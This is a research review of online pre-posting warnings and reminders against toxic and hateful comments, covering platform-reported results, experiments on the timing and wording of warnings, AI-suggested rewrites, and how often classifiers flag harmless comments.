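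The effect on surviving posts was larger in communities with more than seven rules and in those that had relied heavily on AutoModerator. It didn't differ significantly between newcomers and people who already knew the community. If guidance worked mainly by teaching the rules, newcomers should have benefited more, unless people who already knew the community hadn't read the rules either.

### What the platforms report about themselves

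Meta's 2019 announcement called the results of Instagram's comment warning "promising" without giving a number. Tech.co's *Instagram Adds Feature Imploring Users to ‘Be Respectful’* reports that the company later found that users edited or deleted at least 50% of comments after a warning. The figure covers comments that might violate Instagram's guidelines, though Tech.co presents it as evidence about hate speech.

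The threat in some of Instagram's warnings may have contributed to the result. CBS News quoted the company as crediting both immediate feedback and reminders about "the consequences of bullying".

A second Instagram figure, on private messages, comes from an internal study of 70,000 users reported in GotchaMobi's *Instagram is politely reminding you to be nicer*, which reproduces an article from the news site Recode. After seeing a kindness reminder, 30% of users sent fewer messages to creators with large followings. The figure covers messages of every kind, so some of the unsent ones may have been friendly. Some users would also have sent fewer messages without the reminder, because activity varies from week to week.

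Nextdoor has published the most figures, but they measure different things. In 2019, it reported that one in five people who saw its Kindness Reminder pressed "edit", "resulting in 20% fewer negative comments". The 20% reduction would follow only if every press of the button turned a negative comment into an acceptable one. Nextdoor's *Transparency Report 2023* (2024) reported that 36% of people edited or withheld their content after a reminder, and that the reminders reduced the creation of rule-breaking content by 15%. Both figures combine the original reminder with a newer version in which AI suggests a rewrite. Of the people who saw a suggestion, 26% adopted it.

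The closest evidence on hate speech comes from Nextdoor's Anti-Racism Reminder. Nextdoor reported that people who saw it in 2021 edited or withheld their post or comment 34.4% of the time, almost the same as the 35% for the Kindness Reminder that year. People may therefore be about as willing to reconsider a remark when warned about racism as when warned about unkindness. But the figure doesn't show how many of the original remarks were racist, or whether the edited ones were less racist.

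Tinder (2021) reported that a prompt asking "Are You Sure?" reduced inappropriate language in messages by more than 10% in early testing. Members who saw the prompt were also less likely to be reported over the next month, but Tinder doesn't say whom they were compared with. They may only have returned to their usual behaviour. Tinder had also introduced a feature that encouraged recipients to report bad messages, so the number of reports depended partly on how willing recipients were to report.

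YouTube and TikTok gave no results when they announced their warnings. In October 2020, YouTube said that only randomly selected users would see its test reminder, according to 9to5Google, so it may well have data comparing them with users who didn't see it. At the launch in December, YouTube instead reported that daily removals of hateful comments had increased 46-fold since early 2019, according to 9to5Google. That increase reflects better detection and other enforcement efforts. Wadhwa's announcement of TikTok's prompt contains no figures.

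| Platform and feature | Published result | What the platform counted | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, comments | at least 50% | Warned comments edited or deleted | None reported |
| Instagram, private messages | 30% | Users who sent fewer messages to popular creators | None reported |
| Nextdoor, Kindness Reminder, 2019 | 1 in 5 | People who pressed "edit" | None reported |
| Nextdoor, Anti-Racism Reminder, 2021 | 34.4% | Posts and comments edited or withheld after a reminder | None reported |
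| Nextdoor, both Kindness Reminders, 2023 | 36% | Content edited or withheld after a reminder | None reported |
| Nextdoor, both Kindness Reminders, 2023 | 15% less | Rule-breaking content created | None reported |
| Tinder, private messages, 2021 | over 10% less | Inappropriate language in messages sent | None reported |
| YouTube, comments, 2020 | No figure | Not stated | Random selection for the test |
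| TikTok, comments, 2021 | No figure | Not stated | None reported |

More recent announcements contain fewer numbers. Nextdoor (2026) credits its Kindness Reminders with helping neighbours "resolve conflicts before they started", but the announcement gives no figures for how often users edited their comments or how much hurtful commenting fell.

*The AI Referee* (Kernell and Noh, 2026) compares more than 39 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest online news source, from before and after the introduction of two automated systems for flagging incivility. The share of uncivil comments fell significantly each time, among both habitual offenders and other users. The total number of comments fell after the first system was introduced and rose after the second. Like pre-posting warnings, these systems flag comments automatically, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of asking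 authors to reconsider. It also has no control group, so other events could have changed the tone of the discussions.

### Why "a third edited" is different from "6% fewer"

An edit rate is the share of warned comments that are edited, or of warned users who edit their comments. A net reduction is the difference between how much offensive content people post with warnings and how much they would have posted without them, so measuring it reliably requires a control group. The edit rate is usually much larger than the net reduction.

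Suppose that people on a site write 1,000 offensive comments and the classifier flags half of them. Of the 500 authors who see a warning, 34% edit their comment and 12% give up. Half of the edits remove the offence. The immediate reduction is then:

share flagged × (share edited × share of edits that remove the offence + share abandoned)

= 0.5 × (0.34 × 0.5 + 0.12) = 0.145

The site has 145 fewer offensive comments, a reduction of 14.5%, even though 46% of warned authors edited their comment or decided not to post it. The reduction is smaller if some of those who didn't post put the same insult elsewhere on the site, and larger if the warning leads people to write fewer offensive comments later, but an edit rate doesn't measure either effect.

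In Twitter's trial, users edited or cancelled 31% of the replies that triggered a warning, but the warned group sent only 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. Nextdoor's comparable figures are 36% and 15%, though the company doesn't explain how it calculated the second.

Net reductions are hard to compare between platforms because each company counts something different. Twitter counted replies above a classifier's threshold, Nextdoor counted content that broke its guidelines, and Tinder counted inappropriate language in private messages. Tinder's 10% therefore doesn't show that its prompt works better than Twitter's. What people do immediately after a warning is easier to line up:

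| Test | Edited | Gave up | Edited or gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | 22% | 9% | 31% |
| Nextdoor, 2023 | Not given | Not given | 36% |
| OpenWeb, 2020 | 34% | 12% | 46% |
| McClatchy, first site | 36% | about 20% | about 56% |
| McClatchy, second site | 40% | about 20% | about 60% |

Even these percentages measure different things. Twitter reported a share of warnings, so someone who ignored ten of them counted ten times, while OpenWeb and Jigsaw report shares of users. The difference matters when a few people write much of the abuse. On Nextdoor, fewer than 0.5% of users produce nearly 60% of the content that the company removes. If those users ignored every reminder, most of the abuse would remain even if a large majority of all users responded well.

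The platforms also warned people about different kinds of comments. A classifier with a high threshold flags mainly blatant abuse, whose writers may be harder to persuade, while a low threshold also catches mild remarks that are easy to rephrase. If a user ignored the warning, Twitter published the reply as written, but on OpenWeb's sites the comment could still be rejected or held for a moderator. Some of OpenWeb's users may have edited because it was the only way to get their comment published.

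## Do the timing, wording and force of the warning matter?

Timing seems to matter more than wording. In a large experiment, a general message shown when people entered a site did not reduce engagement with harmful posts. Warnings about a particular draft, however, have led people to change it. Reminders sent after posting have had short-lived effects or none. Researchers have compared many wordings and rarely found one that clearly worked best. Most of these studies measured toxicity or incivility, and only the one on suspension warnings counted hateful language that people wrote.

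### A message on entering the site

Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested seven messages on 4,081 people in the United States. Participants saw one message, or none in the control group, and then scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of 14 posts on subjects such as abortion, gun control and racism. They could react to, comment on or share each post. Another 201 people had rated how abusive and how hateful the posts were, which gave each post a harmfulness score from 0 to 10.

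Each message was a short paragraph that ended by asking participants to keep one thing in mind:

- what other people would do (a descriptive norm)
- what other people would approve of (an injunctive norm)
- what they themselves thought was morally right (a personal norm)
- letting their negative emotions cool down
- what was rational
- other people's point of view
- their own reputation

None of the messages significantly reduced engagement with harmful posts. For the most harmful posts, the researchers' model predicts 1.15 reactions, comments or shares per 10 posts in the control group and 1.14 after the descriptive-norm message. The clearest effects were on harmless posts, where engagement per 10 posts was 1.65 in the control group, 2.24 after the personal-norm message, 2.42 after the injunctive one and 2.77 after the descriptive one. Celadin and colleagues consider this increase useful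 in itself, because platforms show popular posts to more people and harmless posts would therefore become more visible.

The experiment is weak evidence against warnings at submission because it measured engagement with harmful posts rather than the effect of such warnings. An angry reaction to a racist post counted as engagement, just like an approving share. The researchers suspect that some messages made people react more angrily to harmful posts and comment on them less, which would partly cancel out. Participants also saw more than 57,000 posts between them but wrote only about 1,500 comments, so few can have had an offensive draft to reconsider.

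The message also came before anything had provoked them. Someone who reads advice about cooling down before opening the feed may have forgotten it by the time a post makes them angry. Twitter's warning, by contrast, appeared right after the user wrote the insult.

The experiment also doesn't show that general reminders never work. Posting the rules helped on Reddit's science forum, but those were the community's actual rules. Celadin and colleagues' norm messages asked people to imagine what others would do or approve of, without giving them any information about it.

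### Warnings while typing

A warning can also appear while someone is still writing. For *Key to Kindness*, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) built a phone keyboard to compare this with a warning shown when the user presses "send". They asked 575 adults in the UK to reply to six conversations designed to provoke them, three in a mock Twitter and three in a mock WhatsApp. Perspective scored the replies for toxicity, and the researchers set the warning threshold at 0.6 to include borderline messages.

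They varied three features, which made eight versions of the warning, and a control group saw no warning:

- **Timing.** The keyboard checked the text after every word, or only when the user pressed "send".
- **Friction.** The user could carry on immediately, or had to wait 30 seconds while the software disabled the keyboard or the "send" button.
- **Presentation.** The warning gave a general statement that the message "may be considered inappropriate", or showed the classifier's score as a percentage.

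In total, 165 people wrote 203 messages that set off a warning, and 62% of those messages scored below the threshold by the time they were sent. Scores fell significantly with every version of the warning but barely changed in the control group.

The effect of timing depended on the delay. Without a delay, messages ended up 0.15 points less toxic when the warning came during typing than when it came on "send". With the 30-second delay, timing made no significant difference. The delay made the warning on "send" more effective but had no detectable effect on the one during typing. This suggests that a small banner shown early can reduce toxicity as much as a forced wait at the end, with less annoyance.

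But each version produced only about 25 flagged messages, too few for a reliable ranking. More than four-fifths of the flagged messages were in the WhatsApp conversations, so the results concern private quarrels with invented relatives and partners much more than public comments. The measures also conflict. Warner and colleagues report that people were more likely to revise a message when the warning appeared on "send", even though scores fell further after an early warning when there was no delay.

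Unfinished sentences may explain part of the apparent advantage of early warnings. Someone typing "I hate you having to drive home so late" first types "I hate you". If the keyboard flags those three words, the toxicity score can fall simply because the person finishes the sentence. Warner and colleagues recognise that a partial message may look toxic when the complete one is not. Such a warning is a false positive that a check on "send" would avoid.

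The researchers also interviewed 17 participants. One who had faced the delay said he would otherwise have sent the message instantly, and that 30 seconds was long enough to think about it. Others expected repeated interruptions to make them angrier in the middle of an argument, especially in a chat app, where people reply quickly. Some preferred early warnings because they could see which words had caused the problem. One woman explained that by the time a warning appears on "send", "you've already committed to it".

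Early warnings also interrupt people who type an angry message with no intention of sending it. Warner and colleagues call these drafts "phantom messages". One participant preferred a warning when she pressed "send" because she could vent first and then change the text. Participants also worried that the keyboard would record words they had deleted, and they were more concerned about privacy in private chats than in public posts.

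Another tool, ConvoWizard, warns people when a discussion seems likely to turn uncivil. Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022), in *Thread With Caution*, tested it on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for good-faith debate. When a user clicks "reply", the software reads the existing comments and estimates the probability that the next one will be uncivil. If the estimate is above 0.55, it tells the user that the discussion is tense. The software then repeats the calculation every five seconds with the user's draft included. A red message appears if the draft increases the risk, and a green one if it reduces the risk in a discussion that was already tense.

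Unlike Perspective, this software takes the preceding conversation into account. Its developers trained it on comments that ChangeMyView's moderators had removed for incivility, so it doesn't measure hate speech in particular. It also predicts how people will respond, so a blunt but legitimate argument that is likely to annoy someone could set off the red message.

After a month with the tool, 47 users completed a survey, and most said it had kept them from posting comments they would have regretted. Only 14 completed the two-month experiment that followed, in which the tool showed its messages in randomly selected discussions. Chang and colleagues compared 334 pairs of replies, each pair by the same person, with one reply written with the messages and one without. In discussions at risk of turning uncivil, people who saw the warning spent 9% longer on their drafts. Their edits tended to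 reduce the estimated risk, while edits made without the warning tended to increase it.

The effects were small, and the same software that measured the risk had shown users how to lower it. The participants were volunteers with an established history on the forum. Chang and colleagues excluded other accounts, partly to keep out trolls who might try to trigger the warnings on purpose. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when they already want to avoid a fight.

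Submission remains the moment with the best evidence, since Twitter's trial there had more than 200,000 real users.

### Reminders after posting

A reminder sent after a comment has appeared is too late to spare the person insulted and can only influence what the commenter writes next. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021) tested whether threatening users with suspension changes what they write later. In July 2020 they identified Twitter accounts that seemed likely to be suspended for hateful language, saved lists of their followers and waited. Twitter suspended 59 of the accounts, and 27 of these had enough followers who used hateful language themselves for the study. The researchers counted followers as using hateful language if at least 3% of their tweets over a month contained a word from a dictionary of hateful terms.

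The researchers randomly assigned the 4,327 followers to receive one of six warnings or none. The warnings were public tweets from accounts the researchers had created, each with about 100 followers. The warnings said that an account the recipient followed had been suspended and that the same could happen to the recipient for using hateful language.

Over the next week, the hateful share of the warned users' tweets was 0.7 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, a 10% reduction from the starting level of about 7%. For the average participant, who posted about eight tweets a day, that means roughly 3.6 hateful tweets in the week instead of 4. The researchers found no effect over four weeks.

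This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring hate speech, but a word list also counts tweets that quote a slur to condemn it. Yildirim and colleagues argue that miscounted tweets would make a real effect harder to detect, which is reasonable if the errors are unrelated to the warning. But users who responded to the warning by switching to words not on the list would appear to have improved.

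The warnings drew more than 200 reactions, according to Popular Science's *Polite warnings are surprisingly good at reducing hate speech on social media*. Some people angrily insisted on their right to express themselves, while others wanted to know which of their tweets had prompted the warning. The researchers found no sign that warned users became more hateful on average. They caution that users might react differently to a warning from Twitter itself, because it is a large company that owns the platform.

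A longer intervention did not do better. The Reddit chatbot experiment *Taming Toxic Talk* tested five approaches in two waves, and none significantly reduced toxic behaviour over the next month. Each of the 893 participants had posted a comment that moderators removed and Perspective rated toxic. The chatbots held 553 conversations, and a control group did not talk to them.

The approach did seem to affect the conversations. In the first wave, the chatbot brought up the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" Many people justified themselves or found the chatbot condescending. Hostility appeared in 29% of first-wave conversations and some self-reflection in 12%. In the second wave, the chatbot began with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive. Hostility fell to 11% and reflection rose to 34%.

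The researchers recruited the two waves at different times and with different invitations, so the gentler approach may not be the only reason for the better results. About 20% of people accepted the first invitation, which mentioned their removed comment, while 9% accepted the second, more general invitation. The people who accepted the second may have been more reflective from the start. Reflection also didn't predict better behaviour afterwards.

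A trial run from Stockholm University was designed to show whether a reminder works better in private or in public. According to the registration by Au-Yeung and Liu (2025), in *Timely Feedback and Toxic Communication*, it took place on a global platform where people collaborate on software. Every hour, a classifier called Detoxify looked for toxic messages, and the language model GPT-4o checked the results to reduce false positives. When users posted their first toxic message during the trial, a computer assigned them at random to one of three groups:

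- **Private reminder.** Only the sender could see a note that the message might appear rude or disrespectful.
- **Public reminder.** The note appeared in the discussion itself, where everyone could read it.
- **Control.** The sender received no reminder.

The researchers planned to enrol up to 500 users in each group between October and December 2025 and follow them for six weeks. They intended to measure how toxic users' later messages were, how many messages they sent and how much code they contributed, which would help to show whether a reprimand makes people politer or just makes them withdraw. The registration contains no results, and a CV that Liu (2026) updated in July 2026 lists no paper with the trial's title.

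### Which wording works best?

Of the appeals tested in these studies, only threats reduced hateful language, but the evidence doesn't show that the threat itself was responsible. All six of Yildirim and colleagues' warnings mentioned suspension, so the study had no warning without a threat for comparison. The versions that stressed how much the user would lose by being suspended had no effect that the researchers could distinguish from zero. The researchers suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language rather than by frightening them.

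The most effective version appeared to be a polite one, which acknowledged the user's right to self-expression before mentioning suspension. A press release, NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings may reduce hate speech on Twitter, new study finds* (2021), attributes a decline of 15% to 20% to this version. But the differences between the wordings could have been due to chance. The researchers had predicted that stronger versions of each appeal would work better than weaker ones, and none of those predictions was confirmed. Politeness was also not the only difference between the polite tweet and its counterpart, in which the sender admitted to not knowing much about Twitter.

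Appeals to norms and empathy have worked less well against harmful behaviour. In Celadin and colleagues' experiment, neither had a clear effect on engagement with harmful posts. On Reddit, one chatbot cited the community's rules and another told stories meant to help people see someone else's perspective, but participants often found both condescending. Norms and stories might work better in a short warning shown when a user submits a comment, but these experiments didn't test that.

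A warning can also explain why the software flagged a comment. In *Key to Kindness*, showing the classifier's percentage score made no difference to how much people toned down their messages. Writers can't tell from a number what is wrong with their message, and one participant asked whether the score reflected the standards of Guardian, Times or Sun readers. Warner and colleagues also mention a concern that people could turn abuse into a game by competing for the highest score.

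Highlighting the offending phrase would make a warning more informative. The Twitter users who asked which tweets had led to their warning wanted that kind of explanation. It would also let commenters recognise a mistake by the classifier, but it would show them exactly which word to disguise. None of these experiments compared warnings with and without the phrase highlighted.

ConvoWizard's messages describe tension in the conversation without blaming the user or advising them whether to post. Chang and colleagues chose this wording after several rounds of internal testing, but the experiment compared it only with no message.

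| Approach | Source | Effect on harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Norms, empathy, reputation, reason or cooling down, on entry | Celadin and colleagues | No significant reduction in engagement with harmful posts |
| Information about tension, while typing | Chang and colleagues | Slightly lower estimated risk of incivility |
| General warning, while typing or on "send" | Warner and colleagues | Lower toxicity scores |
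| Warning with the classifier's score | Warner and colleagues | No better than the general warning |
| Threat of suspension, after posting | Yildirim and colleagues | 10% less hateful language for a week |
| Rules, stories or self-reflection, after posting | *Taming Toxic Talk* | No significant change over four weeks |

The table can't rank the approaches, because each study counted a different outcome and most of them varied the timing and the wording together.

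### AI-suggested rewrites

Some systems, such as Nextdoor's newer Kindness Reminder, now write a revision rather than only asking for one. Researchers are building similar tools for software developers. *ToxiShield* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension meant to detoxify discussions of proposed code changes on GitHub in real time.

A suggested rewrite saves effort, which could help people who are willing to be polite but unsure how to rephrase a criticism. It can also put more pressure on the commenter than an ordinary warning. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) describes a system that explains why a comment is offensive, then displays several milder versions beside the original. The commenter can choose any of them, and the researchers say that removing the original from the list would look like an infringement of free speech. But if the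 commenter keeps the original, the system informs the moderators and may withhold the comment from the site by default. Choosing a milder version avoids this. When the classifier wrongly flags a legitimate comment, the commenter may therefore have to accept the software's wording to publish immediately.

The rewrite may also change what the author meant. In an invented example, someone writes, "You lied to my mother about the repair, you crook." Changing this to "I was disappointed by the misunderstanding about the repair" removes the accusation of lying along with the insult. A hurried user might accept the change without noticing.

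This happened in academic peer review, where a blunt judgement is often the point of the comment. In a test reported in *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite 35 sentences they considered toxic, and judged 28 of the results an improvement. One rewrite described a study's "incremental novelty" as "a positive aspect", although reviewers normally use "incremental novelty" as a criticism. An annotator preferred the original because the rewrite had changed its meaning. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, which probably make fewer such mistakes. But even a much better model can't always tell from a short comment whether its author meant an accusation literally.

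Telling the model to preserve the author's feelings doesn't fully solve the problem. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) describes an attempt to remove toxic wording from Chinese sentences while keeping their emotional stance, so that an angry sentence remains angry. The researchers instructed a language model, Qwen-Max, to replace only the toxic parts, and people then checked the results:

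| Annotators' decision | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Accepted the rewrite unchanged | 482 |
| Corrected the rewrite | 1,085 |
| Judged the sentence not toxic | 709 |
| Discarded the sentence as too toxic | 2,856 |

The annotators kept 1,567 rewrites but accepted only 31% of them without changes. Some of the corrections may have addressed fluency or remaining toxicity rather than a change of meaning. On a live platform, the software would also have suggested unnecessary rewrites for the 709 sentences that weren't toxic.

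More than half of the sentences were discarded, which suggests that many toxic comments have no acceptable polite version. This is a particular problem for hate speech. If a comment consists of contempt for an ethnic group, a polite rewrite must either keep the contempt or misrepresent what the author believes. A rewrite that keeps it could still get a lower toxicity score and be counted as a success.

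Recipients may also find rewritten messages harder to interpret. One person interviewed by Warner and colleagues said that if someone suddenly became polite in the middle of an argument, she would wonder whether they meant it or the keyboard was defusing the situation. Another said, by contrast, that he would take an insult as more deliberate if he knew the sender had been asked to reconsider it and had sent it anyway.

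## How often do classifiers flag harmless comments?

A classifier that looks for hate speech will usually be wrong when it triggers a warning, because so few comments are hateful. One that looks for rudeness in general can be right far more often, and annotators agreed with Twitter's software on 95% of the replies it flagged. A warning on a comment that is rude but not hateful is correct if the aim is to catch rudeness, but a mistake if the aim is to catch hate speech. Software also flags some comments that are neither rude nor hateful.

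### Hate speech is rare

The largest count of hateful posts comes from Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*. They collected every public tweet posted in 24 hours in September 2022 and selected 540,000 for labeling. Three native speakers labeled each tweet, following Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. In random samples from eight languages, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

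Suppose a site receives 100,000 comments with the same share of hateful comments. Its classifier flags 80% of the hateful ones (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

| | Comments | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 290 | 232 |
| Not hateful | 99,710 | 997 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,229 |

Precision is 232 out of 1,229, or about 19%. Four out of five warnings go to people who wrote nothing hateful, even though the software leaves 99% of non-hateful comments alone. The general formula is:

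precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

To reach 95% precision at the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 12 of the 99,710 non-hateful comments, a false positive rate of about 0.012%. The rate in the example is about 80 times higher.

The same software's warnings would also be right more often in some languages than in others, purely because the share of hateful posts differs. Hateful tweets made up 0.60% of the French sample, 0.19% of the English one and 0.11% of the Portuguese one. If the software caught 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, 33% of its warnings would be correct in French, 13% in English and 8% in Portuguese. Comment sections under articles about immigration probably attract a larger share of hateful comments than Twitter as a whole, so warnings there would be right more often.

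The result also depends on how hate speech is defined. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of tweets from the same day, found that an average of 0.7% were hateful. Its annotators also counted attacks on people for their politics, such as a German tweet calling the Greens vermin, whereas the 2026 study covered characteristics such as race, religion and gender. A base rate of 0.7% would raise the precision in the example from 19% to 36% with the same classifier.

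### How real classifiers perform on real tweets

Real classifiers do worse than the one in the example. In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective's identity attack score, popular open-source hate speech classifiers and the language model GPT-5.1. For the classifiers that return a score, they calculated average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier that assigned scores at random would get roughly the base rate, about 0.003.

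| Language | Hateful tweets in a random sample of 30,000 | Perspective's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 |

Perspective beat the open-source classifiers in all eight languages, including Turkish, which it doesn't officially support. Its results are far better than chance but poor for a system that interrupts people. The samples contain so few hateful tweets that small differences between languages may be noise.

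No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Tonneau and colleagues used a broader definition in *HateDay*, so hate was more common, and they found no threshold at which the best classifier's precision and recall were both above 50%.

GPT-5.1 had the same problem, achieving high recall only with very low precision. The 2026 study plots this pattern for each language but doesn't tabulate the figures. Publishers replacing Perspective with a language model can't assume that the false positives will go away. But some of GPT-5.1's apparent mistakes may come from its instructions, which told it to count "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the human annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence.

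OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may do better. But even a model that classified every comment correctly would not match all the labels, because the annotators disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Perspective and the other scoring classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at deciding which ones were hateful. On average, about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. This ranking is useful to a company that employs moderators, who can start at the top of the list and discard the mistakes, but it is less useful for warnings. In the example with 100,000 comments, a site that showed warnings on the 3,200 highest-scoring comments would reach about 145 people who had written something hateful and about 3,055 who hadn't, so fewer than 5% of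 its warnings would be correct.

Published test results can look much better than this. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective on three kinds of English text. Its average precision was 0.95 on HateCheck, a set of tests for known weaknesses in hate speech detection, 0.59 on data sets that academics had assembled, and 0.10 on randomly chosen tweets. The score drops partly because the academic data sets contain a much larger share of hate than Twitter does, but the random tweets also cover topics and targets that the test sets neglect. A publisher choosing a new classifier would learn more from tests on a random sample of its own comments than from a vendor's benchmark score.

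### What the software mistakes for hate

Insults and swearing that attack no protected group are the largest source of false positives. In the 2026 study, such offensive tweets made up 38% of the tweets that the best classifiers scored as most hateful (the top 0.5%). An example from the Nigerian sample in *HateDay* is "Stop spewing rubbish, fool." Hateful and offensive tweets share much of their vocabulary, and offensive ones are far more common: Tonneau and colleagues found 2.5 times as many offensive tweets as hateful ones in French and 19 times as many in Portuguese.

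It would be wrong to warn the person who posted that Nigerian tweet that it looked like hate speech, but TikTok's prompt would be justified because it covers anything "inappropriate or unkind". The precision figures above therefore understate how well the software would detect rudeness, which is what most platforms' warnings are for.

Other flags would be mistakes by either standard. Many of the neutral tweets that scored highest in *HateDay* mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. In one, the writer asked whether the person who had called Ukrainians "subhumans" was a political scientist. People who quote an insult to condemn it, or to report what somebody called them, can trigger a warning in the same way.

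A few letters can also change whether a tweet is hateful. One high-scoring tweet described emigration as a catastrophe, a complaint about people leaving. The annotators might have judged it hateful if it had said "immigration" instead.

Some tweets were impossible to judge without the rest of the conversation. One reply read "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", which could be contempt for migrants or a remark about someone else's choice of words. Tonneau and colleagues found that many of the high-scoring neutral tweets were replies of this kind. This is a particular problem for warnings, which platforms show mostly on replies and comments.

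The software more often missed hateful tweets on which the annotators had disagreed. In most of the 12 samples, it also missed attacks based on politics or gender more often than other hateful tweets. Wrong warnings are also spread unevenly across users.

### What Twitter's 95% measured

Twitter's check measured something different, though its result looks inconsistent with the findings above. Katsaros and colleagues drew a random sample of 2,500 replies that met the criteria for a warning, all written in one week two months before the trial. Five annotators judged whether each reply was toxic, not whether it was hateful. They saw each reply beside the tweet it answered, and the majority decided.

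High precision is much easier to achieve for a common category than for a rare one. Suppose that 5% of replies are toxic and the classifier catches only a fifth of them. In 100,000 replies, it would correctly flag 1,000 and could wrongly flag 52 others before its precision fell below 95%. A hate classifier with the same recall, at a base rate of 0.29%, would correctly flag 58 replies and could wrongly flag only three others.

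The threshold also affects how often harmless comments are flagged. Twitter set it before the trial and hasn't published it, but precision of 95% suggests that it was high and that the software flagged mainly blatant insults and missed milder ones.

Even a small error rate can affect thousands of harmless replies. Users in the warned group wrote 212,848 eligible replies in six weeks. If 5% of those were not toxic, about 10,600 harmless replies were eligible for a warning, although the limit of two warnings a day meant that some drew none. The 95% figure is also uncertain because Twitter couldn't get labels for 571 of the 2,500 replies. Some users had deleted their replies or had privacy settings that hid them, and those replies may have been more or less toxic than the rest.

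The figure also depends on letting a majority of five strangers decide whether a reply is toxic. Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that many other people could find a reply inoffensive even when several annotators called it toxic.

### People disagree about what is toxic

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, published in 2021, describes a survey of how much people disagree about whether comments are toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues recruited 17,280 people in the United States, and each rated 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, which came from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan.

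All five raters agreed on only 15% of the comments. One tweet called somebody "a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two raters considered it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic and one not toxic at all. The researchers chose more of the kinds of comments that had divided people in a pilot study, so ordinary comments would produce less disagreement.

The survey also shows how much a classifier's precision depends on what counts as toxic. Kumar and colleagues treated a comment as toxic if the median of its five ratings was "moderately toxic" or worse. By that standard, only about half of the comments that Perspective scored above 0.9 were toxic, and 37% of those it scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Twitter's annotators could only answer yes or no, so a warning on a reply they found slightly toxic could count as correct, whereas in the survey it would have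 counted as a false positive. Twitter's annotators also saw the tweet that had prompted the reply, and they were judging a different classifier.

To explain the largest disagreements, the researchers examined 100 comments that Perspective had scored much higher than people did, and found that 82 were caused by profanity that didn't bother the participants. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although all five raters found it not at all toxic. The researchers also examined 100 comments that people had rated much more toxic than Perspective did, and 39 of those attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. A site that used this score for its warnings could have shown one to someone posting a compliment and failed to show one to someone posting a racist remark.

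One remedy is to adjust the threshold to each person's taste. Kumar and colleagues tried this using participants' answers about which comments they wanted to see, and average accuracy rose from 37% with a single threshold to 68% with individual ones. This could improve a filter that hides comments from a particular reader, but it would do little for a pre-posting warning, because a public comment may have thousands of readers with different tastes, and the platform has to decide on their behalf whether it warrants a warning.

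### A test of Instagram's live warning

Outsiders can rarely check a platform's own classifier, but Kumar and colleagues tested Instagram's. They manually posted 200 comments from their survey to an account they controlled that had no audience, and recorded which ones triggered the warning.

| Comments posted | Number | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Very toxic or worse, by the middle rating | 150 | 41 (27%) |
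| Not at all toxic, by the middle rating | 50 | 0 |

Instagram's warning missed nearly three-quarters of the worst comments, and the researchers found no common feature that explained which ones got through. Of the comments that triggered the warning, 47% attacked people's identity, so this is one of the few tests in which hate speech, or something close to it, made up much of what a live warning caught.

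The absence of false positives is encouraging, but a sample of 50 benign comments is too small to show that the false positive rate is low. If Instagram's software flagged 6% of all benign comments, a sample of 50 would still draw no warnings about one time in 20. The result is therefore compatible with any false positive rate up to about 6%, and a 6% rate would mean nearly 6,000 wrong warnings in 100,000 comments. To show that the rate was as low as 0.012%, the level needed for 95% precision in the earlier example, the researchers would have had to post about 25,000 benign comments without getting a warning.

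The test comments came from other sites, and Instagram's software compared comments with ones its own users had reported, so it may have done better on typical Instagram abuse. The test is also more than five years old, which makes it weak evidence about the classifier Instagram uses now. Still, it suggests that Instagram, like Twitter, had chosen to miss a lot of abuse to avoid warning people who had done nothing wrong.

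### Fewer wrong warnings or less missed hate

Every platform has to make that choice, and *HateDay* shows that the tradeoff is steep. Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much hate moderators would find if they reviewed a given share of tweets, starting with those the best public classifiers scored highest. The next table applies these results to warnings. It assumes 100,000 comments, of which 700 are hateful, and uses the range the researchers report for most languages and countries.

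| Share of comments flagged | Hateful comments flagged | Other comments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 140 to 280 | 720 to 860 | 14% to 28% |
| 10% | 490 to 630 | 9,370 to 9,510 | 5% to 6% |

Lowering the threshold from the first row to the second warns roughly 350 more people who wrote hateful comments. It also sends about 8,650 more warnings to other people, or about 25 for each additional hateful comment flagged. Many of those people will have written something rude, but software that flags 10% of all comments also interrupts plenty of ordinary conversation.

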